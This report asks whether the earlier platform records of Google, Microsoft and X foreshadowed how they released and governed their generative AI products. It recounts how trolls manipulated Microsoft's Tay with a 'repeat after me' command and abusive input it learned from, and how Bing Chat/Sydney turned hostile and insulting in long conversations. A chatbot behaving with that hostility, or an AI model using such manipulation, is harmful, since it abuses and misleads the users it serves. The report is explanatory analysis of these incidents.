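# Did the platform histories of Google, Microsoft and X foreshadow how they handled generative AI?

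## The three companies and what it would mean to predict their conduct

Google, Microsoft and X (the social network formerly called Twitter) all ran large consumer products on the internet before they released generative AI, software that produces text, images or video at a user's request. Google owns the video site YouTube, and Microsoft makes the Windows operating system and the search engine Bing. Google's chatbot is Gemini, and Microsoft's is Copilot, first released as Bing Chat. X includes Grok, a chatbot built by a company named xAI. The question is whether someone who knew how the older products had fared could have foreseen how the companies would release, correct and police the newer ones.

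In this report, a company's *platform record* is how it ran consumer online products before, or apart from, its generative AI products. Its *AI conduct* is how it tests, releases, documents, corrects and governs its generative AI systems.

Outsiders would benefit if a company's platform history predicted how it handles generative AI, because most of the work that makes a chatbot safe or unsafe happens inside the company. Staff test a model, argue over the results and decide whether to release it, while the public sees the product and whatever the company chooses to publish. Journalists get glimpses of the internal work. In November 2026 IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* relayed a New York Times account of internal messages in which Musk, who controls both X and xAI, shared data suggesting that his engineers trailed their competitors. IBTimes UK said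 it could not verify the messages or the staff changes it described. Outsiders trying to judge a company's safety work have to rely on evidence of about that quality.

Platforms leave a longer public record because millions of people see what a site shows them, researchers can sample it, and regulators can demand figures. For instance, in October 2026 Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, commented publicly on X's first quarterly report to it. According to CNA, X had met its commitments to review suspected illegal hate and terror content within agreed times, but Ofcom still had concerns about how well X removed such content. An outside body could therefore judge X's measured performance against deadlines. The record also has gaps, partly because X spent years off the stock market after Musk bought it. Social Media Today noted that X's return as part of a listed company could bring new figures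 on users and revenue.

If a company's platform record is a good guide to how it handles AI, regulators and customers could use that record to judge AI conduct they can't observe. Otherwise, relying on it would lead them to distrust a company that has changed for the better, or to trust one whose good record depended on people who have left or circumstances that have changed.

### Ownership and structure

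Google belongs to the holding company Alphabet, and Sundar Pichai is chief executive of both. Its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, took its present form in 2023 and builds the Gemini models. Until October 2024, however, the Gemini app's team was part of the Knowledge & Information division, together with Search, advertising, maps and shopping (9to5Google, *Google announces big reorg*, 2024). In *The AI opportunity* (2024), Pichai told employees that moving the team into Google DeepMind would improve feedback and allow "fast deployment of our new models". In the same note, he credited Knowledge & Information with AI Overviews, the generated summaries above Google's search results.

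Google DeepMind changed leaders in August 2026. Pichai and Demis Hassabis announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Koray Kavukcuoglu would run the laboratory, oversee the Gemini models and app, and report to Pichai. Hassabis, who had led the laboratory, became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Neither reorganization involved YouTube. The managers who set YouTube's rules work in a separate part of Google from those who release Gemini, though under the same chief executive. Using YouTube's history to predict how Google handles Gemini therefore assumes that something the whole company shares, such as its top management or its dependence on advertising, shapes both.

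Microsoft is harder to classify, because for most of the period another company built the models behind its chatbot. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, since 2019, and the two companies signed a new agreement in October 2025 (Microsoft, 2025). HotHardware's *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* puts the resulting stake at roughly 27%, worth about $135 billion. The earlier contract supplied Microsoft with models but barred it from independently pursuing artificial general intelligence (roughly, a system that matches people across most intellectual work) and from training any model above a set amount of computation. These limits were in place when Mustafa Suleyman joined in March 2024 to run the consumer AI unit, which includes Copilot (Fortune, 2025).

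Those limits no longer apply. In November 2025 Suleyman announced a team to build advanced models in house. In April 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI amended their deal again. Microsoft keeps its license to OpenAI's models through 2032, but the license is no longer exclusive. *Building a hill-climbing machine* (Suleyman, 2026) then presented seven in-house models under the name MAI, and *Microsoft Expands Its In-House AI Model Lineup at Ignite* (The Agile Brand Guide, 2026) reported more in November.

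By the summer, the MAI models still did little of Copilot's work. The Decoder's *Copilot goes cheap as Microsoft phases out OpenAI and Anthropic models*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, reported that they handled tens of thousands of requests a week in Excel and Outlook, a small fraction of the total. In the same month, OpenAI called its GPT-5.6 the "preferred model" for Microsoft 365 Copilot, but Republic World's *Amid Talk of a Widening Rift, OpenAI Declares GPT-5.6 the New Face* pointed out that OpenAI never explained what this meant in practice. Copilot now divides its tasks among models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Microsoft also put Jacob Andreou in charge of the consumer and business versions of Copilot in March 2026 and moved Suleyman to model building, GeekWire reported. By October, according to the newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026), Charles Lamanna was running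 Office and Copilot.

Microsoft's AI conduct is hard to define because when Copilot answers badly, the fault may lie in a model that another firm trained. But Microsoft chose the model, built the product around it and decided when to release it, and its history with Windows or Bing is a fair basis for predicting those decisions. That history is much less useful for predicting how OpenAI trained a model.

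X has the most complicated history of the three. Musk bought Twitter in 2022 and founded xAI in 2023. The AI Track's *SpaceX and xAI Merge in Deal Valuing Company at Over $1 Trillion* describes xAI as having emerged from X, but Infobae's *SpaceX renombra su división estrella a SpaceXSI tras la nueva directiva* (2026) says it started as an independent company, which fits better with xAI's later purchase of X on 28 March 2025. That all-stock deal was worth $33 billion, and Fortune (2026) quotes Musk as saying at the time that "xAI and X's futures are intertwined." SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, absorbed xAI on 2 February 2026. Wealth Professional's *SpaceX begins launch sequence with historic IPO filing* takes the dates of both deals from SpaceX's prospectus.

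SpaceX sold shares to the public in June 2026. It renamed its AI business SpaceXAI in July and SpaceXSI in October, with "SI" standing for "super intelligence". The original name, xAI, is the simplest to use for the whole period. Musk kept control throughout. SpaceX's *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026) puts his share of the votes at 84.3% before the sale and about 83.6% after it, enough to choose the board. The social network's finances are now reported together with the chatbot's. The investor Tomasz Tunguz found that X's advertising and subscriptions are included in SpaceX's AI segment, which brought in $3.2 billion of the group's $18.7 billion revenue in 2025.

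Elon Musk has controlled Twitter since 2022 and Grok since its beginning, whereas YouTube and Gemini share only their top management, and Copilot has mostly run on models from outside Microsoft. This is a reason to expect past conduct to carry over more at X than at Google or Microsoft, though it is only an expectation and concerns Musk more than the company.

### Terms from platforms and from AI

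*Trust and safety* is the usual name for the staff and systems that write and enforce a platform's rules on harmful content. Some staff draft the rules. Software and users flag posts that may break them, and reviewers decide whether to remove a post, limit its reach or suspend the account. On a social network, most of this work starts after a user has posted something. A chatbot produces the content itself, so the team has to prevent bad answers through training, filters and limits on features. A company that was good at removing posts could be bad at preventing such answers.

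A *recommendation system* picks what each user sees next. Typically, the software first narrows an enormous catalogue to hundreds of candidates. It then estimates how likely the user is to click on, keep watching or reply to each one, and sorts the candidates by a score built from those estimates. People at the company decide what goes into the score, so a site can push harmful material to a wide audience even though no single item breaks a rule. The choice of score therefore belongs in the platform record as much as the removal of posts does.

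A *system prompt* is a set of standing instructions that the developer gives a chatbot before the user writes anything. The model processes these instructions along with the conversation, so editing them changes the chatbot's behavior without retraining. Developers can fix or introduce a fault this way within hours, and users normally don't see the prompt.

A *model card* is a document that a developer publishes with a model to state its uses, limits and test results; longer versions are called system cards. A *frontier safety framework* is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and what it will do if a model has them. A card describes one model, usually at release, while a framework contains commitments about models that may not exist yet. Both let outsiders see some of a company's AI conduct, but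 the company writes them and decides which results to include. Readers who want to know how the model behind Microsoft's Copilot was tested may also need OpenAI's documents.

### Three conditions for a prediction

Resemblances between an old episode and a new one are easy to find once both are over. A real prediction is one that someone could have written down before the AI product existed, that is specific enough to be proved wrong, and that distinguishes one company from another.

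Setting an early cutoff date for the evidence guards against hindsight. Google and Microsoft have run consumer products for decades, and their histories include rushed and cautious launches, quick apologies and long denials. Whatever either company later does with a chatbot, somebody can find an old episode that looks like it. For Bing Chat, the usable record therefore ends before its release in 2023.

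Timing makes Grok a harder case. At the end of 2022, a forecaster could not have made a prediction about xAI, because Musk had not yet founded it. She could have made one about Musk, based on his first few months of owning Twitter and what she knew of his other companies. X's conduct since March 2025, when Grok's maker acquired it, doesn't count as an earlier record. Ofcom's October 2026 remarks on hate and terror content are therefore evidence of how X behaves now, but they can't show that anyone could have foreseen Grok's troubles.

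A forecast also has to be able to fail. "There will be a scandal" can't fail in any useful sense, because it has no date or definition of a scandal, and a company with hundreds of millions of users will eventually do something that fits. "Microsoft will ship too early" has the same weakness, since people can argue forever about what "too early" means. At the end of 2022, someone could have made a testable forecast that any chatbot released by a Musk-controlled company by the end of 2025 would come with less published safety testing than Google's chatbot of the same year. That forecast specifies the parties, the document to look for and the deadline, and it would be wrong if Musk's company published as much as Google.

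That forecast also meets the demand for separation, because it expects different things of different companies. Suppose instead that someone had predicted a faulty launch at each of the three, and that each duly had one. The forecaster would have been right three times and would have learned nothing from the histories, since a person who had never heard of YouTube or Windows could have made the same guess about any company entering the market. (Statisticians put this in terms of a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false.)

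Competition is a rival explanation for how the companies handled generative AI. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (August 2026) described Google as struggling to keep pace with OpenAI and Anthropic. Musk had named his engineers' group chat "Sell compute because we can't compete", according to an account relayed by IBTimes UK, and SpaceX was renting computing capacity to both Anthropic and Google. If all three companies faced similar pressure when they launched their first chatbots, it could have made them similarly hasty, whatever their pasts.

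Three companies is also a very small sample. A random guess at which company will behave worst is right one time in three, and a random ranking of all three is right one time in six, so even a perfect ranking would be only modest evidence that the platform record helps predict conduct. More detailed forecasts, about the kind of failure or how a company responds to it, can add some weight. Specifying whose history a forecast relies on can also help, because the history of an owner, a division or a type of product may suggest a different forecast than the history of the company.

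Another weakness in the evidence affects every pair of cases. The episodes people remember from YouTube, Windows, Bing and Twitter, and from the chatbots that came later, are mostly well known because they went wrong, so they are not a random sample of what the companies did. Suppose a company made 200 changes to its platform and later 200 changes to its AI products, with ten bad failures in each set. A writer who looked only at the failures would leave out the 380 changes that went quietly and could match every bad AI launch to a bad platform launch. The same matching would be possible even if the company's history had no bearing on its AI work.

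Nobody outside the companies has a full list of launches, so this problem can't be fully solved. But it helps to look at features of a case that don't follow from its being famous: how long the company took to act, who made the decision, whether it explained the fault in public, and whether the same fault came back. A search for resemblances tends to miss cases in which a company handled its AI product better than its old record would suggest, so those cases deserve particular attention.

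## Microsoft's Tay in 2016 and Bing Chat in 2023

Microsoft has twice released a chatbot that was insulting people within days. Tay appeared on Twitter in March 2016, and Bing Chat opened to the public in February 2023. But the bots became abusive for different reasons, and Microsoft had far more warning the second time.

### Tay's day on Twitter

Microsoft's research arm and its Bing unit launched Tay on Wednesday, 23 March 2016. Tay was an experimental chatbot with its own Twitter account. It imitated a young American woman and replied to people who wrote to it. Within hours it was posting racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft took it offline less than 24 hours after launch. By Friday the company was apologizing, as Vanian (2016) reported in *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*.

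Some of Tay's posts took no skill to elicit. If a user tweeted "repeat after me" at the bot, it would post whatever message came with the command, according to The Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2016). The message then appeared on a Microsoft account, where anyone could screenshot it.

Tay also learned from its conversations. Its website said that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. Harvard's *TayTweets with Trolls*, a student case note, explains that the bot used people's replies to refine its model of conversation. A group of users who sent it enough abuse could therefore change what it wrote to everyone else. According to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, the account began by parroting users and ended by producing inflammatory posts of its own. Microsoft's apology mentions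 only "a vulnerability", so it's hard to say how much of the damage came from the command and how much from the learning.

That apology, Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), is more informative about testing. Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft's research arm, wrote that the company had built a lot of filtering, run extensive studies with different groups of users and stress-tested the bot under various conditions. The stress tests were meant to make talking to Tay "a positive experience". He added that Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made "a critical oversight" about this attack.

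Lee's account suggests that Microsoft tested Tay thoroughly, but not for the kind of behavior it met on Twitter. People in a company's user study mostly try to use the product, whereas strangers on Twitter could watch each other's successes, copy them and compete to get worse replies from Tay. Microsoft also drew confidence from XiaoIce, a chatbot that some 40 million people were using in China, and Lee presented Tay as a way to find out whether the idea would work in a very different culture. But XiaoIce's success was weak evidence of how an organized group of American Twitter users would behave.

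Lee blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" but took full responsibility for failing to foresee it. He promised to bring Tay back only once Microsoft could better anticipate malicious intent.

### Zo and the responsible AI rules

Microsoft never brought Tay back as a lasting product. Its successor, Zo, avoided subjects such as politics and religion, which made offensive answers less likely without making the bot better at handling those subjects.

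The more lasting changes were to the company's own rules. Microsoft adopted AI principles and created an Office of Responsible AI to turn them into requirements. In 2022 that office published a 27-page document on applying the principles across Microsoft's products (Matsakis, 2023, *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’*). Microsoft and OpenAI also set up a joint Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft dates the board's processes to 2021 and says the two companies agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its use in a product.

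By the time Microsoft was preparing Bing Chat, it had written rules, staff to interpret them and a body that could review a new model. It had none of these when it released Tay, at least not in this form, and they were the best reason to expect a smoother launch.

### Sydney before and after the launch

Microsoft began testing a chat feature code-named Sydney in India in late 2020, using earlier models than the one it later released worldwide. On 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, a user in India named Deepa Gupta complained about the bot on Microsoft's support forum. In the exchange that Gupta posted, Sydney became hostile after being told that Sophia, a humanoid robot, was better than Bing's AI. It wrote that no one would listen to a complaint and that Gupta was "irrelevant and doomed". Fortune (2023) could not confirm that the replies were authentic but found them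 similar to those American users later received.

Another user wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely. Matsakis found that the customer service representative who replied didn't seem to know what product the complaint was about. Microsoft had thus received a public warning but had no reliable way of getting it to the people building the chatbot. Willison (2023), in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, called the thread a "stunning new twist" because it contained all the behavior that users were reporting three months later. Microsoft has since closed the forum, but an archived copy of the thread survives.

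Microsoft presented the new Bing on 7 February 2023 and opened it to a limited but growing group of users. The best-known hostile conversation came soon afterwards, when Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, talked to the chatbot for two hours and came away "deeply unsettled" and "even frightened" (Mollman, 2023). The bot called itself Sydney during the conversation.

Two senior Microsoft executives then gave explanations that don't fit the Indian complaints. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab", Fortune reported. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran advertising and web services, tweeted that Sydney had been running in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later conceded that his staff seemed to have missed some complaints. Scott may well have been right that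 lab testing would not have found the fault, but it had come up in Microsoft's own trial in India.

In June 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also warned Microsoft against building an early, unreleased version of GPT-4 into Bing. Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses* relays OpenAI's concern that the chatbot might give "inaccurate or bizarre" answers. If the Journal's report is right, Microsoft heard about the problem from its supplier as well as from its users. In 2016, by contrast, Lee could say that his team had not seen the attack coming, and no known forum thread contradicts him.

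### Why the long conversations went wrong

A chatbot of this kind writes each reply by continuing the text in front of it, which includes the developer's instructions, everything the user has written and the bot's earlier replies. The instructions make up most of that text in the first exchange but only a small part by the thirtieth, when the long transcript strongly influences what comes next. If the eighth reply is irritable, the most natural continuation is a ninth in the same tone. A user who objects adds to the quarrel that the model is continuing.

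Short tests tend to miss this. Suppose, for illustration, that each exchange has a one in a thousand chance of making the bot hostile for the rest of the conversation. A team that ran a hundred test conversations of five exchanges each would have about a 60% chance of seeing no hostility. But about one in 17 people who talked to the released bot for 60 exchanges would see it. The real odds surely varied, since they depended on what people wrote. An argumentative user could presumably provoke hostility quickly, while someone asking for restaurant hours might never see it.

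Microsoft did test Bing Chat. Brad Smith, the company's president, said that researchers, policy experts and engineers had studied the potential harms together and built special tools to measure them. But people usually ask a search engine something and leave, so it would have been natural to test the bot mainly on questions and a few follow-ups. Good results on those would have revealed very little about how it would behave in a two-hour conversation about its feelings.

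Developers can make a model less prone to this by training it on examples of good and bad replies. Press accounts conflict on how much of that training the model behind Bing had received by February 2023. Depending on which accounts are right, Microsoft either released a model with an avoidable weakness or underestimated how hard the weakness was to remove.

Microsoft responded by capping each conversation at five turns, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India*. A turn is one message from the user and one reply. The Decoder expected the shorter chats to reduce the outbursts. The cap didn't change the model, but it kept most users away from the conditions under which it misbehaved. The cap was quick to introduce and fairly effective, but it also removed much of what distinguished the product from ordinary search.

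Bing Chat failed differently from Tay. Tay carried what it had picked up from one user into its conversations with others, so a small group could corrupt its replies to everyone on Twitter. Bing Chat started each conversation afresh, so nobody could corrupt it for everyone. But a single persistent user could bring out its hostility without an organized attack, and would usually be the only one to receive it. A filter that blocked "repeat after me" would have helped a good deal with Tay but hardly at all with Bing Chat.

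### The dispute over GPT-4 in India

The Indian trial later became part of a larger argument about whether Microsoft had followed its own rules. In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in the New Yorker that Microsoft had released an early OpenAI model in India without completing a required safety review. *OpenAI #16*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a passage describing how Tasha McCauley, then an OpenAI board member, learned of it. As she was leaving a board meeting, an employee asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had briefed the board for many hours without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, then an OpenAI researcher, said the matter "was kind of completely ignored".

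Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarizes the accusation that Microsoft tested GPT-4 through Bing in 2022 without telling users or getting clearance from the Deployment Safety Board, although OpenAI had advised against the test. The article also says that Microsoft did not disclose the test to OpenAI's leadership. OpenAI's advice is consistent with its leaders not knowing about the test only if the advice came from other people at OpenAI, or if Microsoft asked first and then ran the test without telling the leaders.

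Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw at first told the New York Times that the Indian tests had not involved GPT-4, but the company later confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India. As Madhyamam reports it, the confirmation did not cover the safety review, so the claim that Microsoft bypassed the board rests mainly on accounts from people who were then at OpenAI.

Some of those people have since given evidence in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Courthouse News reported McCauley's testimony that Altman had told OpenAI's board that three variants of ChatGPT had gone through the safety board when only one had. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists the deployment in India among the red flags that led OpenAI's board to briefly dismiss Altman in 2023. McCauley took part in that decision and has an interest in defending it, but she testified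 under oath, and her account suggests that the review was easy to skip, whichever company was responsible.

The dispute also affects how the November 2022 complaints should be interpreted. Microsoft said in February 2023 that its Indian trial had used "earlier models", which suggested that Gupta had been arguing with a much older system than Bing Chat. If an early GPT-4 was already answering some users in India in 2022, Gupta may have used a system closely related to the one Microsoft launched eleven weeks later. Nobody has shown which model produced those replies.

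### The end of the ethics and society team

While Microsoft was preparing the new Bing, it was shrinking one of the groups that might have slowed that work. The ethics and society team worked with product designers to apply the company's AI principles to its products. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* reports that the team had roughly 30 people in 2020, including engineers, designers and philosophers. A reorganization in October 2022 left about seven. On 6 March 2023, a month after the Bing launch, Microsoft told the remaining members that it was eliminating the team.

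Platformer obtained a recording of the meeting that followed the October cut. In the recording, John Montgomery, a corporate vice president, said that Scott and Satya Nadella, the chief executive, were pressing hard to get OpenAI's latest models "into customers hands at a very high speed". An employee asked him to reconsider, but he declined because "the pressures remain the same". He assured the team that it was evolving and not going away, but Microsoft eliminated it five months later.

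Microsoft replied that it had moved the work, not abandoned it. Most of the people who left the team in October took other jobs within the company. The Office of Responsible AI remained, and Microsoft said it had spent six years adding people to that office and to product teams who were accountable for putting its principles into practice. *Microsoft’s A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal* (Meyer, 2023) said the cut raised the question of whether the company thought it could focus too much on ethics. Microsoft's arrangement has some merit, since people inside a product team can influence a design early. But they also answer to a manager with a launch date, and former employees told Platformer that product staff often didn't know how to apply the principles until the ethics team showed them.

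Before Microsoft released an earlier product, Bing Image Creator, in October 2022, the team warned in a memo that the tool could closely imitate a living artist's work from a short prompt, and proposed blocking living artists' names. Employees said that Microsoft launched the tool in its test countries without blocking them, while Microsoft said that it had modified the tool to address the concerns in the memo. Either way, the team had identified the problem before the release, but its managers could decide how much of its advice to take.

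The final layoff in March 2023 can't have caused the failures in February. The October cut could have contributed, but the team's known warnings were about images and artists, and there's no evidence that a larger team would have caught Sydney's hostility. The episode does show that Microsoft's leaders were in a hurry. They had told investors that every percentage point of the search market they took from Google would be worth $2 billion a year in revenue.

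### Did Tay teach Microsoft anything?

In a podcast interview released on 10 February 2023, Scott said that after Tay, Microsoft had concluded that "we need to really get serious about responsible A.I. safety and ethics" rather than swearing off chatbots. He gave this favorable account three days after Bing Chat's launch, before Roose's conversation with it had become news. Fortune suggested that Tay's failure may have helped Microsoft get ahead of Google.

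Part of his case holds up. Microsoft did not repeat Tay's specific mistake, since strangers could not retrain Bing Chat by talking to it. The company opened the chatbot to a limited group before releasing it more widely, and it had rules and reviewers that it had lacked in 2016. When problems arose, it shortened the conversations and kept the product running. Google had no comparable chatbot on the market at that point, so Microsoft would have given up a lead if Tay had frightened it away from the whole field.

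But Microsoft should also have learned from Tay to ask what hostile users would do to a chatbot. Matsakis thought executives could be forgiven for missing a few forum posts, but not for forgetting that chatbots tend to misbehave when users provoke them. The forum posts, OpenAI's reported warning and Tay itself were all signs of that risk.

Microsoft also still believed that some testing has to happen in public. In 2016 Lee wrote that doing AI well means having to "iterate with many people and often in public forums", with great caution. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* quotes Yusuf Mehdi, who headed consumer marketing, telling Axios in February 2023 that "you can't build the perfect product in a lab". Scott said much the same to Roose. Someone who had read Lee's apology closely could have correctly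 forecast in 2022 that Microsoft's next big chatbot would reach the public before the company knew how it behaved under pressure.

A general forecast based on Tay would not have distinguished Microsoft from its rivals, however. Matsakis mentions that Meta had recently withdrawn a bot trained on scientific papers after it invented a study on the benefits of eating crushed glass, and the NYU center says several of the leading AI companies test their products "in the wild". More specific forecasts based on Tay would have been wrong. Bing Chat's problems did not come from organized trolls teaching it racial slurs, and Microsoft did not withdraw it within a day. Tay was an entertainment experiment that Microsoft could switch off with little loss, whereas Bing Chat was its best chance in years to take business from Google.

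A year later, Microsoft explained a new problem more as it had explained Tay in 2016. Copilot, the renamed Bing Chat, gave a user, Colin Fraser, mixed messages on whether to kill himself. Microsoft said that people had deliberately crafted prompts to get past its safety systems, and that it had strengthened its filters. Fraser told Fortune (2024) that he had done nothing particularly sneaky. Lee had at least accepted full responsibility for not anticipating hostile users, whereas in 2024 Microsoft treated them as outside the intended use of the product.

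Microsoft has continued to develop its formal rules. Its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* submission lists red teaming, in which testers imitate hostile users, among the company's methods. Tay's testers evidently didn't do this well enough. Microsoft has since divided its internal standard into separate duties for those who develop a model and those who deploy it. That division would have been useful in 2022, when OpenAI was building the model and Microsoft was deciding who would try it first. But the Deployment Safety Board was also a sensible rule on paper, and it is disputed whether anyone followed it in India.

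Tay and Bing Chat show how Microsoft releases AI, but they are only indirect evidence about its platform record. Tay was itself an AI product, built partly by the Bing unit that later produced Bing Chat, and it misbehaved on a social network that Microsoft didn't own. The two cases therefore show some continuity between the company's chatbots. Windows security is a better test of whether Microsoft's older consumer business foreshadowed its AI conduct. The company had promised to put safety ahead of new features long before it announced Recall, an AI feature that takes regular snapshots of a user's screen.

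## Microsoft's security record, from the 2002 Gates memo to Recall

On 15 January 2002 Bill Gates, Microsoft's chairman and chief software architect, e-mailed the company's full-time employees about a plan he called Trustworthy Computing. The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) printed the whole text. Gates wrote that features had made Microsoft's products attractive but wouldn't matter unless customers trusted the software. Staff who had to choose between adding a feature and fixing a security problem were now to fix the problem. If a feature might compromise someone's privacy, "that problem gets solved first".

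Gates mentioned the attacks of September 2001 and a year of well-publicized computer viruses. One of the worst was Code Red, a worm (a program that copies itself across a network). It infected more than 300,000 machines through Microsoft's web server software, according to Silicon UK's *Microsoft’s Trustworthy Computing*. Gates also had a commercial reason to act. Microsoft was staking its future on .NET, a plan to deliver software as services over the internet, and he warned that people wouldn't use the company's other work if they couldn't trust that platform.

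The plan met with some skepticism. As his example of good practice, Gates cited a change to the e-mail program Outlook that stopped some viruses. The Register pointed out that Microsoft had made this simple change only after years of public humiliation. Cherry (2002), in *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing*, counted the plan as Microsoft's third security initiative in a year, but gave it a better chance of success than the others because it came from the top. Schneier on Security's *Results, Not Resolutions* (2002) proposed judging Microsoft by what it did next, since trust "has to be earned".

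### The Security Development Lifecycle

As a first step, Microsoft planned to have 7,000 programmers stop development for February 2002 and take security training, according to USENIX's *Bill Gates M/S (1/15/2002): “Trustworthy Computing”*, which cites the New York Times. Gates also announced intensive reviews of Windows, modeled on one that the makers of Microsoft's programming tools had finished in December 2001.

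These efforts grew into the Security Development Lifecycle, a series of checks that a team completes while building a product. Developers first learn about common attacks. The team then writes down its security and privacy requirements, including which flaws are serious enough to delay a release. During design, it draws up a threat model, which maps where data enters the product, where the product keeps it, and who could read or alter it at each point. Programmers avoid functions that often cause flaws and run tools that scan the code for known mistakes. Testers feed the finished program malformed input to see whether it breaks. Before release, security specialists review the results, and the team prepares for flaws that outsiders may find later.

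Code Red exploited a flaw of the kind these checks can catch. The worm sent the web server a request too long for the memory set aside for it. The excess overwrote neighboring data, which let the attacker's instructions run. A threat model would have marked the server as risky because it took requests from anyone on the internet. Safer programming functions could have prevented the overflow, and tests with overlong requests could have revealed it. Switching the server off by default would have protected people who didn't need it.

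According to Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022), the lifecycle began with Windows, and the company rewrote it for every team after others complained that it suited only Windows. BetaNews' *10 years after Bill Gates' Trustworthy Computing memo* (2012), by a former member of Microsoft's security response team, likewise credits the memo with transforming the company. Both accounts come from insiders, but the training, the reviews and the lifecycle were real changes, and they outlasted the bad publicity of 2001. These changes mostly concerned software that people were writing or revising, and did less for old systems that Microsoft kept running.

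### The Exchange Online intrusion

In May and June 2023 hackers broke into mailboxes on Exchange Online, Microsoft's e-mail service for organizations. Microsoft calls the group Storm-0558, and investigators associate it with the Chinese government. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China, and the hackers downloaded about 60,000 e-mails from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of officials and outside experts, investigated the intrusion. Its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) gives an unusually detailed outside view of how Microsoft made decisions about security.

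When a user logs in, Microsoft's identity system issues a token, a digital pass signed with a secret key. The mail server checks the signature and lets the user in. Anyone with the key can forge tokens. Storm-0558 had a key that Microsoft had created in 2016 for consumer accounts and had meant to retire in March 2021. Microsoft used to replace these keys by hand, but it stopped in 2021 after the process contributed to a major outage. It had no automatic replacement for consumer keys and no alert for keys that were too old. A second flaw let tokens signed with a consumer key also open business and government mailboxes.

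In 2021 Microsoft stopped replacing the keys to avoid another outage, choosing reliability over security, though Gates had promised customers both in 2002. It then left the security problem unsolved for two years. Commercial haste isn't the obvious explanation for all of this.

The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion. Its staff had set up an alert based on a detailed access log, which they could see only because the department paid for a premium license. Microsoft blocked the stolen key within about ten days of hearing from them, but it was slower to correct its public account. In September 2023 it said the hackers had probably found the key in a crash dump, a file that a computer saves when software fails. Microsoft soon realized it had no evidence that any such file contained the key, and admitted this to the board in November. It corrected the public statement only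 in March 2024, after the board had asked about it repeatedly. Microsoft had told the board that the errors were "not material", but the board disagreed.

The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that Microsoft's security culture "was inadequate and requires an overhaul", and that the company had "deprioritized both enterprise security investments and rigorous risk management". It quoted Gates's memo to show how far Microsoft had drifted from it, and advised the company's leaders to consider putting security work ahead of new features until security had improved substantially. The board said that any one of the failings might have been understandable on its own, and acknowledged that Microsoft had cooperated fully.

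The board compared Microsoft with other cloud providers and found that they had security controls Microsoft lacked. Investigators linked Storm-0558 to a campaign that had breached Google and many other companies in 2009. According to the board, all the other major providers had since worked to protect their identity systems against such attacks. This comparison is better evidence than a list of Microsoft's failures, because it suggests that Microsoft was worse than its peers at protecting identity systems.

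Microsoft's main answer was the Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide program to strengthen its products and internal systems. Microsoft began the program in November 2023, while the board was still investigating, and expanded it the following spring. In May 2024 Satya Nadella, the chief executive, told staff to put security ahead of other priorities, much as Gates had. The initiative was still running in October 2025, when Microsoft cited it in a text reposted by the forum user erek in *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks*. The initiative is hard to judge from outside because Microsoft reports on its own progress.

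### Recall

That same May, Microsoft announced Recall, a feature that takes pictures of the screen. Software on the computer reads the pictures and makes them searchable, so a user can find a web page or message from weeks earlier without remembering where it was. Microsoft designed Recall for Copilot+ PCs, a new class of computers with a chip for running AI, and planned to switch it on by default, according to the blogger Voss.

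Recall retrieves old material and doesn't write anything new, so it isn't generative in the way Copilot is. But it shows how the Windows business treated an AI feature it badly wanted to ship, and it is closer to Microsoft's platform record than either of the company's chatbots is.

Recall stored its screenshots on the user's own computer, so they didn't have to pass through Microsoft's servers. But according to Tech Newsday's *Microsoft’s Recall feature raises new security concerns despite overhaul*, the first version kept them in unencrypted files, along with logs of the user's activity. Storing data locally offers little protection against a malicious program that is already on the machine. Such a program could normally steal files and watch what the user does from then on, but with Recall it could also copy a record of what the user had been reading and writing for weeks. The security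 researcher Alexander Hagenah released TotalRecall, a tool that showed how easily someone could extract the data.

Threat modeling starts with the questions of where a product keeps sensitive data and who can read it, so it should have revealed this problem early. Either nobody at Microsoft asked those questions about Recall in time, or the company announced the product despite the answers. Only weeks earlier, the board had advised Microsoft to deal with security risks before deploying new features.

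Microsoft quickly retreated, limiting Recall to members of its Windows Insider testing program on 13 June 2024, according to GeekWire's *One year after its rocky launch*. The feature missed the launch of the computers it was meant to help sell. Microsoft also missed an October date for the redesigned version, gave it to testers in November and released it generally in April 2025, about eleven months after first announcing Recall. The new version encrypted the stored data and tried to leave out sensitive material such as financial details. Users had to turn the feature on themselves and confirm their identity before viewing their history.

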